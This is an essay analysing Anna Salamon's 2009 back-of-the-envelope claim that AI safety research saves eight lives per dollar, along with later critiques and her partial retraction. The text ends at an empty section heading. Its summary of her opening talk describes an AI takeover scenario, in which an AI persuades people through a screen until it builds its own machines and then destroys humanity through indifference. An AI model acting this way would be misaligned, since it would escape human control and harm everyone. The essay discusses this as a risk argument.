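# Anna Salamon's 2009 back-of-the-envelope case for AI risk research

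## The Singularity Institute and the talk of October 2009

On the afternoon of 4 October 2009, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the last talk of the Singularity Summit in New York. Her title was "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters: A Back-of-the-Envelope Calculation". People remember the talk mainly for her estimate that a dollar spent on the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would save about eight lives on average.

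The number comes from an ordinary expected-value calculation. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a cyclist with a $600 bicycle might guess that it has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen this year, or 1 per cent if she buys a better lock. The lock cuts her expected loss from $30 to $6, so it is worth $24 to her, and she should buy it if it costs $15. She will probably never find out whether it helped, because the better lock makes no difference in 96 years out of 100.

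The cyclist has also done a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a quick estimate that multiplies a few rough guesses. It takes a minute and shows which guess matters most. But the errors multiply too, so if three guesses are each double the true value, the answer will be eight times too high.

With people in place of the bicycle, the expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing them. The stakes are largest for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If seven billion people are alive and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 7,000 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly have made no difference.

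### The institute and its Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a non-profit that worked on how to make a very powerful AI safe for humans. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "Singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology starts to change faster than people can follow.

In a February 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, 2011), the Singularity Institute described a handful of full-time staff and expenses of around $500,000 a year. Salamon earned $36,000 and was working with her colleague Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic publications. *SIAI* (2011), a review by an outsider who had not given the institute money, found in its tax filings that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, and a few other large donors supplied most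 of its revenue. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, close to a quarter of a year's spending at the 2011 rate. A small institute that relied on a few donors had an obvious interest in a high estimate of what a donation buys, which is a good reason to check Salamon's inputs one by one.

The institute's public face was the Singularity Summit, a conference it founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive. The 2009 edition ran on 3 and 4 October at the 92nd Street Y. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, Myers (2009) counted more than 800 attendees and put the price of a weekend ticket at $498. Myers also reported that two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the subject vital to long-term investing. Kurzweil was the main attraction, but Salamon was scheduled to speak at both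 the start and the end. The schedule in *Video of Intel guy who talks about programmable matter* (2009), a blog post from the week before, lists her for half an hour at 9:05 on Saturday morning and for the final twenty minutes on Sunday, from 4:40.

### The four claims of the opening talk

Salamon's Saturday talk, "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion", made the argument that her Sunday talk quantified. An intelligence explosion might follow if minds clever enough to design technology began to design cleverer minds, which then did the same. She credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Two records from that day give the same outline of the talk. Bryan Bishop posted a rough live transcript to a mailing list, in a thread that Jata (2009), in *Singularity Summit*, had started for swapping notes, and Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, summarized the talk in a page.

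Salamon's first claim was that intelligence can radically transform the world. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she compared it to Archimedes' lever. Almost any goal could be served better than it is now, and a smarter agent is better at finding improvements and ways to reach them. Such an agent would not need much physical power at first. A system that controlled only the pixels on a screen could persuade people to act for it until it had built machines of its own. Past a certain point, she argued, the best step towards almost any long-term goal is to build a still more intelligent system that shares the goal.

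Her second claim was that the change may be sudden. Biological evolution works over millions of years and culture over thousands or less, and she saw no reason why digital minds should keep to a human pace. The first one would be hard to make, but it could then be copied, and if it ran on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions. Researchers could alter such a mind and test the result in minutes, whereas raising a human takes twenty years, and every gain in intelligence would speed the search for the next. Wood drew the cautious conclusion that nobody can rule out a very fast transition.

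Salamon then argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about. The whole case for spending money depends on this claim. In her argument, an AI rearranges matter to suit its goals, and most ways of rearranging humans or their surroundings are fatal to humans, so the AI needs no malice to kill us. Salamon considered some reasons for hope and rejected each. An AI that wanted trading partners could design better ones than us. It might ignore us as we ignore ants, but humans have left less and less of nature alone as they found new uses for it. And if it took over our culture, it could scrap and rewrite it the way a programmer replaces old code.

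Salamon's last claim was that a controlled intelligence explosion could save us. Control would have to come beforehand, since steering an explosion already under way would be like managing an atomic bomb in mid-blast. Designers would need to predict the behavior of only one mind, rather than every possible mind, and its goals would have to stay fixed as it grew. "You do actually have to get it right the first time," she told the audience. Still, she thought people could immediately start making gradual progress in moral psychology and in the theoretical computer science of prediction and decision.

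Salamon stressed that none of this relied on Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or on any other model of accelerating change. That makes the argument hard to refute with a failed forecast, but because it is meant to hold for almost any powerful AI, whenever it arrives, it gives no odds on any particular one. The third claim is the most open to objection, because it relies on goals compatible with human survival being a tiny part of all possible goals, and engineers do not choose goals at random. In Bishop's transcript, her wording also changes from "would kill us" in her opening list to "could kill us" where she argues the point, which might change any estimate based on the claim by a factor of ten.

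Attendees also disagreed about timing. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a review for Discover of nearly every talk, wrote that the computer scientist Itamar Arel suggested human-level AI was perhaps ten years away and asked for a show of hands. Most of the audience disagreed. The Singularity got little attention outside the summit. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned it.

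### Earlier sums of the same kind

Near the end of the opening talk, Salamon described the stakes as 6.7 billion living people plus all their potential descendants. Others had already made calculations about stakes of this sort.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential descendants humanity loses for each second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support roughly 10³⁸ simulated lives in a century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ of them. If only biological humans are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential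 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom also considered a person who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He put this in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes existential risk one very important cause among several, and choosing between them depends on detailed calculations of where one can do the most good. But he added that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy the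 settled galaxies, their own stake becomes enormous. Salamon's closing talk made a similarly narrow count, multiplying by the world's present population, so a listener could accept her conclusion without caring about trillions of unborn people.

Bostrom did not estimate costs, but Jason Matheny did in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). Matheny granted that the probability of any given extinction event may be very low, but argued that the expected value of preventing one could still be high because it includes the value of all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause human extinction. Salamon's calculation took the same form, multiplying a change in risk by the lives at stake and comparing the result with a cost. The inputs differ a good deal in quality, though, because astronomers can count and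 measure asteroids, while there was no record of past intelligence explosions to draw on. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, later built on Matheny's estimate by sorting asteroids by diameter.

### Roles, goals and written estimates

Much of the closing talk survives. MIRI lists an audio recording and a transcript for each of Salamon's two talks, and people arguing about the eight lives in 2013 were still citing timestamps in the video. The archive does not include the abstract, which The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of the Singularity movement, linked to in its live coverage of the Summit.

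Salamon spent the first part of the talk on how people make decisions. She said they act out of habit and culture, and from roles more than goals. For example, people spend four years in medical school because being a doctor seems important to them, without doing the basic research into salaries that would let them compare it with other careers. She said a little strategic thinking would get people much more of what they want.

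Her remedy was to write estimates down and set goals by them, following two principles. The first was to make the estimate explicit even when it is a poor one. The second was to distrust it. "Don't trust this calculation too much," she said of her own figures, and she advised anyone who found that the stakes might be high to recalculate with more care. Writing down the guesses and multiplying them lets a critic point out which factor is wrong, which isn't possible with a mere hunch that AI is dangerous or that the danger is nonsense. The second principle is needed because a written number looks more solid than the guesses behind it, and people can easily repeat it without the warning.

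The New Atlantis's blogger, who had already called Salamon's opening speech "fairly standard", complained of a "strangely long wind-up" in praise of estimating things and asked, "Does Salamon think she invented utilitarianism?" (Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.) The timings support the complaint about length. Salamon reached her first principle a little after seven minutes and had her result on the screen by twelve and a half, which left about five minutes for the whole calculation.

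The blogger made a better point about medical school, which was that a salary survey would settle the matter only for someone who mainly wanted money, not for someone whose goal was to be a doctor. The blogger asked whether Salamon spoke at conferences because it maximised her finances. This is a fair reply to the example, but the advice still holds, because a student who is set on medicine would do well to spend an afternoon finding out what the work is like before she gives it four years.

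The post has less detail on the calculation. It records two inputs from the five minutes of arithmetic, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives, along with the blogger's guess that the 7 per cent meant the chance of the world ending. The blogger remarked that such estimates always have "a touch of the absurd about them" and that these seemed especially silly, but did not challenge any of the inputs. Salamon ended the talk by urging people to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks of the Singularity and, in the blogger's telling, to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. The blogger called the talk an anticlimax. Khan, who had found her opening talk hurried at the end, wrote only "Preach it girl!" about this one.

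## The calculation and its assumptions

Salamon built her estimate from four probabilities. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters, lists them:

- Someone eventually builds a powerful AI before humanity dies out in some other way: 80 per cent.
- An AI without safeguards (whatever would make it safe for humans) kills us: 80 per cent.
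- We manage to make the safeguards: 40 per cent.
- Current work is what saves us: 30 per cent.

The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768, which Salamon gave as about 7 per cent. Multiplying that by about 7 billion people gives roughly 500 million expected lives.

Salamon then converted the total into lives per dollar. "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives," she said, having just given the same figure for half a day of someone's time. A commenter who transcribed the line under a fundraising notice from the Singularity Institute (2011) added that her slide stressed the same point.

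### The implied cost

Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, with 500 million lives at stake, implies a total cost of about $62 million. Using the exact product of the four probabilities gives $67 million, so $60 to $70 million is a fair range. The same division for time gives about 625,000 half-days, or 1,250 years of work for one person at 250 working days a year. Since she set $100 equal to half a day, she was valuing labour at $50,000 a year. These figures are a reconstruction, and she may have reached the eight lives another way.

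The implied cost of $62 million would have funded the Singularity Institute for about 125 years at its 2011 spending rate of about $500,000 a year. The figure looks more like a guess at what a whole field might spend before a powerful AI arrives.

### What the 7 per cent means

The second probability is easy to misread. The LessWrong post shortened it to "AI will kill us", and a commenter had to put the words "without safeguards" back. If the AI kills us whatever we do, it makes no sense to go on and multiply by the chance that safeguards save us. With the missing words restored, the four numbers divide the future into five outcomes:

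| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Humanity dies out before anyone builds a powerful AI | 20% |
| AI arrives and would have been harmless even without safeguards | 16% |
| AI arrives and kills us because we lack safeguards | 38.4% |
| Safeguards save us, and would have done so without current work | 17.9% |
| Safeguards save us because of current work | 7.7% |

The 7 per cent in the last row is the chance that the work saves humanity, not the chance of the world ending, as The New Atlantis guessed. On Salamon's numbers, the chance that AI kills everyone is about 38 per cent, and would be about 46 per cent without current work.

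Listeners also disagreed about whose work Salamon meant. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* took the 7 per cent as the chance that the Singularity Institute's own work would save the world. Others who watched the video thought she was valuing a good outcome in general, with the institute studying only one route to it. The implied cost favours the wider reading. If the institute alone had a 30 per cent chance of making the difference, and did it on one year's budget, the answer would be about 1,000 lives per dollar. But Salamon ended by asking for money for the institute, so people had good reason to apply her figure of eight lives per dollar to a donation there. Doing so also assumes that the institute would use a dollar as well as the average group in the field.

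### Testing the four guesses

Some readers thought the inputs were made up. One called a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content" and preferred the outside view, judging a case by the record of similar cases. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, applied this to engineering. The commenter argued that although the *Titanic* sank and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers succeed often enough when lives are at stake that nobody would call failure the default.

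The comparison is reasonable, but engineers' safety record is a better reason to raise the 40 per cent than to change the 80 per cent. Engineers earned that record with machines that had safeguards, often after earlier ones had failed, whereas the 80 per cent is about an AI with none. If we raise the 40 per cent to 90, the 30 per cent has to fall, because engineers who nearly always make their machines safe will mostly do it without help from a small group that started early. If we left the other numbers alone, the product would more than double, to 17 per cent, and a more cheerful view of engineers would wrongly make safety work look more valuable. A commenter on the same post asked why, if safety is so easy, any group able to build an AI wouldn't take precautions once it was making real progress.

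Each probability has to assume that the earlier ones on the list have come true. The 40 per cent, for instance, must be the chance of making safeguards for AI that would kill us without them, which is probably the hardest kind to make safe. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Without safeguards, an easy one kills us 60 per cent of the time and a hard one always does. We manage to make safeguards 60 per cent of the time for an easy one and 20 per cent for a hard one. The averages are Salamon's 80 and 40 per cent, whose product is 32 per cent, but the true chance that safeguards save us is 28 per cent. The error is small, but a stronger link between the factors would make it larger.

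Errors in the guesses themselves can distort the result more. Halving all four cuts it sixteenfold, from 7.68 per cent to 0.48 per cent. At the same cost, a dollar then saves half a life instead of eight lives, which is still only $2 a life. Raising the cost to $1,000 a life, roughly what people then hoped to pay through the best health charities, would require dividing every factor by more than nine. The chance of AI ever arriving would fall to about 8 per cent, and the chance that current work makes the difference to about 3 per cent.

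This makes the conclusion look safer than it is, because the four guesses aren't equally uncertain. It would be hard to defend an 8 per cent chance of AI ever arriving. But the chance that a particular body of research decides the fate of humanity could be 30 per cent, 3 per cent or one in a million, and Salamon had no record of similar cases to narrow it down. At one in a million, with the other guesses unchanged, the price is about $35,000 a life.

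The result also depends heavily on the 7 billion figure. A LessWrong reader built an online calculator with what he believed were Salamon's numbers as its defaults, and reported that "huge returns happen with almost any sort of existential risk research". Any project assumed to have a modest chance of preventing extinction looks like a bargain, so the estimate is little help in choosing between AI and, say, asteroids or pandemics. The reader did see one advantage in working on AI, since a successful AI could solve the other problems too.

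### The average dollar and the next one

Even if all four guesses are right, dividing total lives by total cost gives the average effect of a dollar, but a donor needs the marginal effect, the benefit of one more dollar on top of what others are already giving. A commenter on *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* wrote that the more important figures for a decision were how much difference "my own possible actions could make on the margin".

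The gap can be large in either direction. Suppose that spending starts at $1 million and that every doubling cuts the risk by the same amount. Six doublings bring it to $64 million, close to the implied cost, so each cuts the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. The first doubling costs $1 million and saves about 90 lives per dollar, while the last costs $32 million and saves fewer than three. On this pattern, someone who gave early, when hardly anyone was funding such work, would have saved many more than eight lives per dollar. But research may need to reach some minimum scale before it helps at all, in which case an early dollar saves nobody unless others give too.

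*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* tried to estimate directly how much each extra dollar would reduce the risk from AI. It came out of an evening's brainstorming at a "rationality minicamp". It assumes a 10 per cent risk from AI, and that 30 per cent of AI researchers don't yet take safety seriously but would if journals published 100 good papers on it, at $100,000 each. In the model, one researcher drawn at random makes the breakthrough, and humanity survives if that person is careful. Every dollar then cuts the risk by three in a billion. The post converts this to a little over two lives per dollar, counting only the 7 billion people alive, but three in a billion times 7 billion is 21, so the post's figure is too low by a factor of about ten.

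The post's author was still "instantly suspicious" of the result, but estimated that AI safety would be an extraordinarily good deal unless the model left out a penalty of at least a thousandfold, and couldn't find one. Commenters identified part of such a penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, pointed out that caring about safety doesn't give a researcher the ability to build a safe AI, and that if one researcher is persuaded to stop, another will continue the work. Another commenter argued that commercial or military competition favours reckless projects, so the winner won't be a random draw. The same commenter thought that these assumptions also inflate the odds of the institute's own team building a safe AI. This also applies to Salamon's last two factors, because safeguards have to exist and be included in the AI that gets built first. The model is only loosely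 marginal, because it assumes that the hundredth paper persuades as many people as the first.

### Whose lives count

Although some of Salamon's omissions make her figure too high, leaving out future generations lowers it. Giving them even a little weight yields a far larger number, as Bostrom's calculations show.

But using the present population is hard to reconcile with the first of her four probabilities, which is that AI arrives eventually, with no date given. If AI arrives in 200 years, none of the 7 billion will be alive to be saved. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* describes a view that avoids this problem by counting the harm to whoever is alive when disaster strikes, while still leaving out the people who would have been born afterward. The 7 billion then stands in for a later population of about the same size. The post notes that this population will probably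 be older, so extinction would take fewer years from each person, which makes prevention somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective.

### Salamon's own caveats

Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, then immediately said that she had discussed it with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust", a claim she later withdrew. She said the result might be ten times lower if there were a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually instead of in a sudden explosion. That would be 0.8 lives per dollar, or $1.25 a life, which she still considered an unprecedented amount of good for the money.

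Salamon can consistently distrust the number and trust the conclusion, because the research would still be a bargain if the number were wrong by a factor of ten. But people discussing the estimate test only the assumptions they think to question. If they all accept that early research has a fair chance of being decisive, they will all conclude that it is a bargain, however many of them there are. A tenfold margin of error also doesn't allow for work that backfires. Salamon's calculation assumes that current work either saves humanity or makes no difference. If it can also make things worse, for example by speeding up AI more than it speeds up safeguards, the chance of that must be subtracted from the 7 per cent, and the result could be negative.

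### Clean and messy AI

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gave a concrete example of how this could happen. The author could find no strong arguments against Salamon's figures but applied them only to "clean" AI, which arrives fast and in which intelligence is as definite as the number of neutrons in a reactor. "Messy" AI arrives more slowly, its intelligence depends on its surroundings, and it progresses through experiment as well as proof. The author gave clean AI a 20 per cent chance, messy AI 60 per cent and everything else 20 per cent, then redid the calculation.

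| | Clean AI | Messy AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives before humanity dies otherwise | 80% | 70% |
| It kills us without safeguards | 80% | 80% |
| We manage safeguards | 40% | 30% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 20% |
| Product | about 7% | about 3% |
| Chance of this kind of AI | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that the work saves us | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The two results are practically the same, given how rough the inputs are. But the second column assumes an institute devoted to making messy AI safe, and the author knew of none. The Singularity Institute was working on clean AI, so on these figures the result that applied to its supporters was 1.4 per cent, a fifth of Salamon's estimate.

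Donations might have done less good than estimated. The author thought that the institute discouraged work on messy AI, and that if its views caught on among AI researchers, a messy AI would be more likely to arrive without safeguards. A donation could then cause more deaths than it prevented. Messy AI is three times as likely as clean AI in this model, so the whole benefit would be gone if the institute's influence raised the risk from messy AI by a little over two percentage points.

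Commenters doubted that the two kinds of research would interfere with each other. One noted that researchers draw ideas from both. Another argued that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra unit of work on clean AI would probably do more good. The reply was that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI safe. The leading AI systems built since then are large neural networks, which people understand mainly by testing them, so the author was right that messy AI was more likely. The post's only evidence on whether the institute's work made such systems more dangerous is an impression of the advice that people gave on LessWrong.

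### What it is worth to find out

Salamon concluded that the best next step was to learn more about which kind of AI to expect, which is close to the point of her title, "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters". The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if we learn more before making it, and the figures for clean and messy AI are enough to calculate it. Someone who can support only one kind of work and has to choose now should choose work on messy AI, which has a 1.8 per cent chance of saving humanity. Someone who could first find out which kind was coming would always choose the right work, raising the chance to 3.2 per cent (1.4 plus 1.8). The extra 1.4 percentage points are worth about 100 million expected lives, so even a study with a one in a thousand chance of settling the question would be worth about 100,000.

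These numbers depend on the same guesses as the estimate of eight lives per dollar, and on the assumption that the answer would change what people do. Learning whether the true figure is eight or 0.8 lives per dollar doesn't help a donor who would support AI safety work either way. But a donor who would give elsewhere if the work turned out to be useless or harmful has good reason to spend an afternoon recalculating, which costs $100 at Salamon's rate.

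## Donors, critics and Salamon's retreat, 2009 to 2014

Soon after the talk, a donor on LessWrong asked why he should give $1,000 to the Singularity Institute instead of the SENS Foundation, which funds research on reversing ageing. So far he had given SENS about six times as much. A safe AI seemed to him more valuable, but a cure for ageing looked likely to come sooner and might keep him alive until the AI arrived. He also found it easier to see how an extra dollar sped up a laboratory than what it did at the institute.

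Salamon replied at length that the institute was short of money and that its staff had no time for a backlog of projects, including many academic papers. Another $1,000, she wrote, would pay for nearly a month's work by someone like the participants in its 2009 summer fellowship. That programme had cost about $30,000 and involved 15 people for varying periods over three months. At least three of them had gone on doing useful research, and at least three others planned to earn money and donate it. She said she "might very crudely ballpark" the benefit at eight expected current lives saved per dollar donated, plus a far larger number of potential future lives.

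Salamon had not made clear in the talk whose work the figure of eight lives per dollar referred to, but here she applied it to donations to the institute. She also used an average to answer a question about the next $1,000. In the talk, half a day of work cost $100 and saved 800 lives. At that rate, a month of about 42 working half-days would save some 34,000 lives, and a summer fellow would do nearly that much work for $1,000. The talk's figures therefore imply about 30 lives per dollar, unless a fellow's month was worth much less than an experienced researcher's, as it may well have been.

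She suggested that the donor try a similar estimate for SENS, starting with how many years sooner it would bring longevity medicine. At eight lives per dollar, $1,000 given to AI risk research saves 8,000 people. If ageing kills 100,000 people a day, the same gift to SENS would do as much good if it brought a cure forward by about two hours. It is hard to say whether $1,000 would do that, so the donor's choice is no easier.

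Another reader compared the figure of eight lives per dollar with the best life-saving charities GiveWell had found and called the institute at least 1,500 times more effective. He added that $150 could save as many people as Oskar Schindler did. Eight lives per dollar is 12.5 cents a life, so he must have been assuming that the best charities saved a life for about $190. GiveWell's 2009 estimate for the health charity VillageReach was "under $1000", and at $1,000 a life the institute would be 8,000 times more effective.

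The reader's $190 is close to the $200 figure that many people were repeating at the time. Steinhardt (2014), in *Another critique of effective altruism*, traced that figure to a claim by the philosopher Peter Singer in 2009. One commenter objected that Singer's book of that year criticized charities for such optimistic estimates, and another replied that Singer had seemed to endorse $200 in a 1999 newspaper article. The low figure made the institute look less exceptional than Salamon's number implied. The reader noticed that an ordinary charity does a little good with each donation, while the institute would either succeed completely or fail completely, but he decided that this didn't affect the expected value.

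### The 2011 fundraiser

GiveWell wrote in June 2010 that people had asked it several times about the value of donating to the Singularity Institute. In the summer of 2011, a group of backers offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000, and Salamon's figure of eight lives came up in the comments under the institute's announcement. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, called it "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true.

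Another commenter, who had not watched the talk, restated the figure as a probability. Eight lives out of seven billion is about one in 900 million, or roughly a one in a billion chance of averting human extinction per dollar. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, so doubling its budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction (1 in 1,750 without the rounding). The commenter ignored the matching offer and any fall in the value of later dollars. They thought the result didn't sound "obviously crazy", but it was higher than they would grant an organisation merely for claiming to reduce extinction risk.

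Restating the number this way makes it easier to accept, but people have no intuition for probabilities this small. The table shows the result if the estimate of eight lives is too high by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand.

| Lives per dollar | Cost per life | Chance that doubling one year's budget averts extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $0.125 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 0.8 | $1.25 | 1 in 17,500 |
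| 0.08 | $12.50 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 0.008 | $125 | 1 in 1,750,000 |

None of the chances in the last column sounds obviously crazy for a small group working on an important problem, so the test can't be used to choose between 12.5 cents and $125. Still, one commenter in the thread replied that the original figure matched their own estimates, and that no credible procedure could give a result ten or more times lower. This claim went further than Salamon, who had told her audience that a soft takeoff might lower the result by a factor of ten.

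### What a prior can rule out

Jacob Steinhardt, later a machine-learning researcher, took the opposite view in the same discussion. He wrote that if a back-of-the-envelope calculation produced such a number, it was probably wrong. First, he argued that a figure like eight lives per dollar should have a low prior probability, meaning its probability before one sees a particular estimate, so it takes a lot of evidence to make it believable. Second, he argued that believing "sketchy" arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad general policy, and that somebody would have to explain why this one was different from the others.

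The first reason is weaker than it looks unless the prior is very low. Suppose that one cause in 1,000 saves eight lives per dollar and the rest save almost nobody, and that a calculation like Salamon's is ten times as likely to turn up for a cause of the first kind. Her calculation then raises the chance that her cause is of that kind from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. The expected result is 0.08 lives saved per dollar, or $12.50 per life. GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, was around $1,600 per life. The nets would be the better buy only if the prior were below about 1 in 128,000.

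Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher in AI alignment, replied that his own prior did not rule out leverage of this kind. The disagreement depends largely on what one compares the institute with. No measured charity came near saving eight lives per dollar, which suggests a very low prior. But hardly any of those charities were trying to prevent a disaster that would kill everybody. If such a disaster is likely and few people are working on it, early work could plausibly have an unusually large effect. Christiano's position requires only that evidence be able to settle the matter, even if the estimate of eight lives is wrong.

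Steinhardt's second reason, which doesn't need an extreme prior, is that someone who acts on every sketchy argument for a huge payoff will mostly be acting on mistakes. Such a person will also be easy to exploit for anyone who can multiply a small probability by a large payoff. He added that if there were many opportunities with such large potential benefits, he would be first in line to take them, but he seemed to have only one chance to reduce the risk by a small amount. He preferred bets that one can repeat until the results average out. That preference is odd for a donor who cares only about the total good done, because other donors are making other bets, and the results can average out across all of them.

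Steinhardt also doubted that the institute had picked the best approach. If P is the current risk, he thought that winning over mainstream AI researchers might reduce it to 0.97P, while the institute's approach would reduce it only to about 0.999P. With P at 40 per cent, close to Salamon's figure, the institute's whole programme would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of averting extinction. That comes to 2.8 million expected lives saved, fewer than the estimate of eight lives per dollar implied for doubling the institute's budget for a single year. Even so, if the programme took 20 years at $500,000 a year, each life would cost less than $4. Persuading mainstream researchers would save 30 times as many lives if it cost the same.

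The commenters on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* argued over the same choice. Yudkowsky wrote that all academic persuasion does is "buy time, and not very much of that", because the next team in line would go ahead anyway. Another commenter replied that the main benefit would be to get university researchers working on safety. Universities employed far more clever people than the institute ever would, and already had the money to pay them. This seems the better argument, because Yudkowsky's objection applies to researchers who become worried but don't change topic, while those who switch to safety help produce safeguards.

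### Are estimates the best we have?

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, replied that estimates are the best we have. A donor who has to decide today will indeed rely on some guess, written down or not. But Steinhardt had asked how far a particular estimate should move a prior, and Nesov didn't answer that.

Steinhardt returned to the point in January 2014, in his essay on effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. He described a pattern in which someone makes a bold claim and, when pressed, offers a rough justification and adds that "estimation is the best we have". He named nobody, though the description fits the 2011 exchange well. He complained that this reply ends the conversation just when someone should do some background reading. He added that speculating is more fun than research, and that outsiders could think people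 were doing it for that reason.

He had some evidence that first estimates tend to be too hopeful. The estimated cost of saving a life through the best charities had risen from Singer's supposed $200 to GiveWell's $1,600, and one commenter remembered a later GiveWell figure of $3,400.47. That is a seventeenfold rise for charities whose work people could inspect. Salamon's estimate had never been checked that way, and it would probably get worse too.

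Shulman, Salamon's colleague at the institute, argued for more explicit estimates in the comments on *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*. If an employer will match an employee's gifts to one charity but not to another, the employee has to decide whether the second is at least twice as good, even without an explicit estimate. Shulman also wanted people to state the uncertainty and track record behind a number. A sceptic replied that he struggled to think of cases where such estimates had proved useful, and that people comparing two figures tend to forget how much stronger the evidence for one of them is. A reader had already made this kind of comparison with Salamon's figure in 2009, multiplying her eight lives by a charity's cost per life to get 1,500.

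Lavrov (2012), a harsher critic, argued in *All heil the Robot Jesus*, a mocking reply to the institute's defenders, that the eight lives weren't an estimate of expected value. He pointed out that an expected value is a sum over all the consequences of an action, and that Salamon had added up only one favourable chain of them. He compared this to claiming that stopping a butterfly from flapping its wings saves eight lives because each flap has a 1 per cent chance of leading to hurricanes that kill 800 people. That calculation leaves out the hurricanes that a motionless butterfly can lead to.

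There is no reason to think a butterfly's flapping is worse than its keeping still, so the two effects cancel and the best estimate is zero. There is some reason to expect safety research to help more often than it harms, but the calculation includes no guess about how much more often. If the work had a 55 per cent chance of reducing the risk and a 45 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected benefit would fall by nine-tenths. Lavrov suggested that the institute might annoy journal editors and make sound safety research harder to publish. He also imagined an AI built to promote human welfare that maximises suffering because of a misplaced minus sign. He told readers to ignore that scenario as well, because he had hand-picked it, just as Salamon had hand-picked hers.

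### Kruel's quotation and Salamon's reply

On 22 September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the institute, published a blog post listing numbers about it. One entry read "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", with Salamon's name after it. The institute took that name only after its 2012 Summit, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, so the line can't be a word-for-word quotation from 2009. A commenter later posted Kruel's line under Steinhardt's essay, and an argument followed over whether it was fair.

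Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, objected that Kruel had left out important context, especially Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. But he also quoted her next claim, that the bargain seemed robust, and wrote that he "definitely" disagreed with it. One of Kruel's opponents was less conciliatory, insisting that Salamon had been valuing a good outcome from AI in general, not donations to the institute.

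That is a reasonable reading of the talk, but in her answer to the SENS donor, Salamon had given the figure for dollars donated to the institute, in almost the words Kruel used. Kruel's line was therefore a fair account of what she had once claimed, but it dropped "expected" and "very crudely", so a reader could easily mistake it for a measured result.

Another critic asked whether Muehlhauser's view was now the institute's official one, since as far as he knew it had never retracted the estimate. He accused Salamon of making up numbers and multiplying them to get a self-serving result. By then she was running the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught courses in clear thinking, and he wondered whether this was what people paid for. Someone on the institute's side replied that it had no official positions on research questions, only the opinions of individuals.

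Salamon then said that she agreed with Muehlhauser and that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate of the impact of a donation was "lower (though still high)", and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. One participant later described this as a retraction, which is only partly right, because Salamon still thought that donations did a great deal of good.

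Someone asked her for a rough number, suggesting that even a range such as $1 to $50 per life would be interesting, but no number followed in the thread. That range would have implied cost-effectiveness 8 to 400 times lower than the 2009 figure, though even at $50 per life the work would have been about 30 times cheaper than GiveWell's $1,600. "Lower (though still high)" could describe either end of the range, so it gave a donor much less information than the written estimate Salamon had recommended in her talk.

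## GiveWell's objection and the effect on effective altruism

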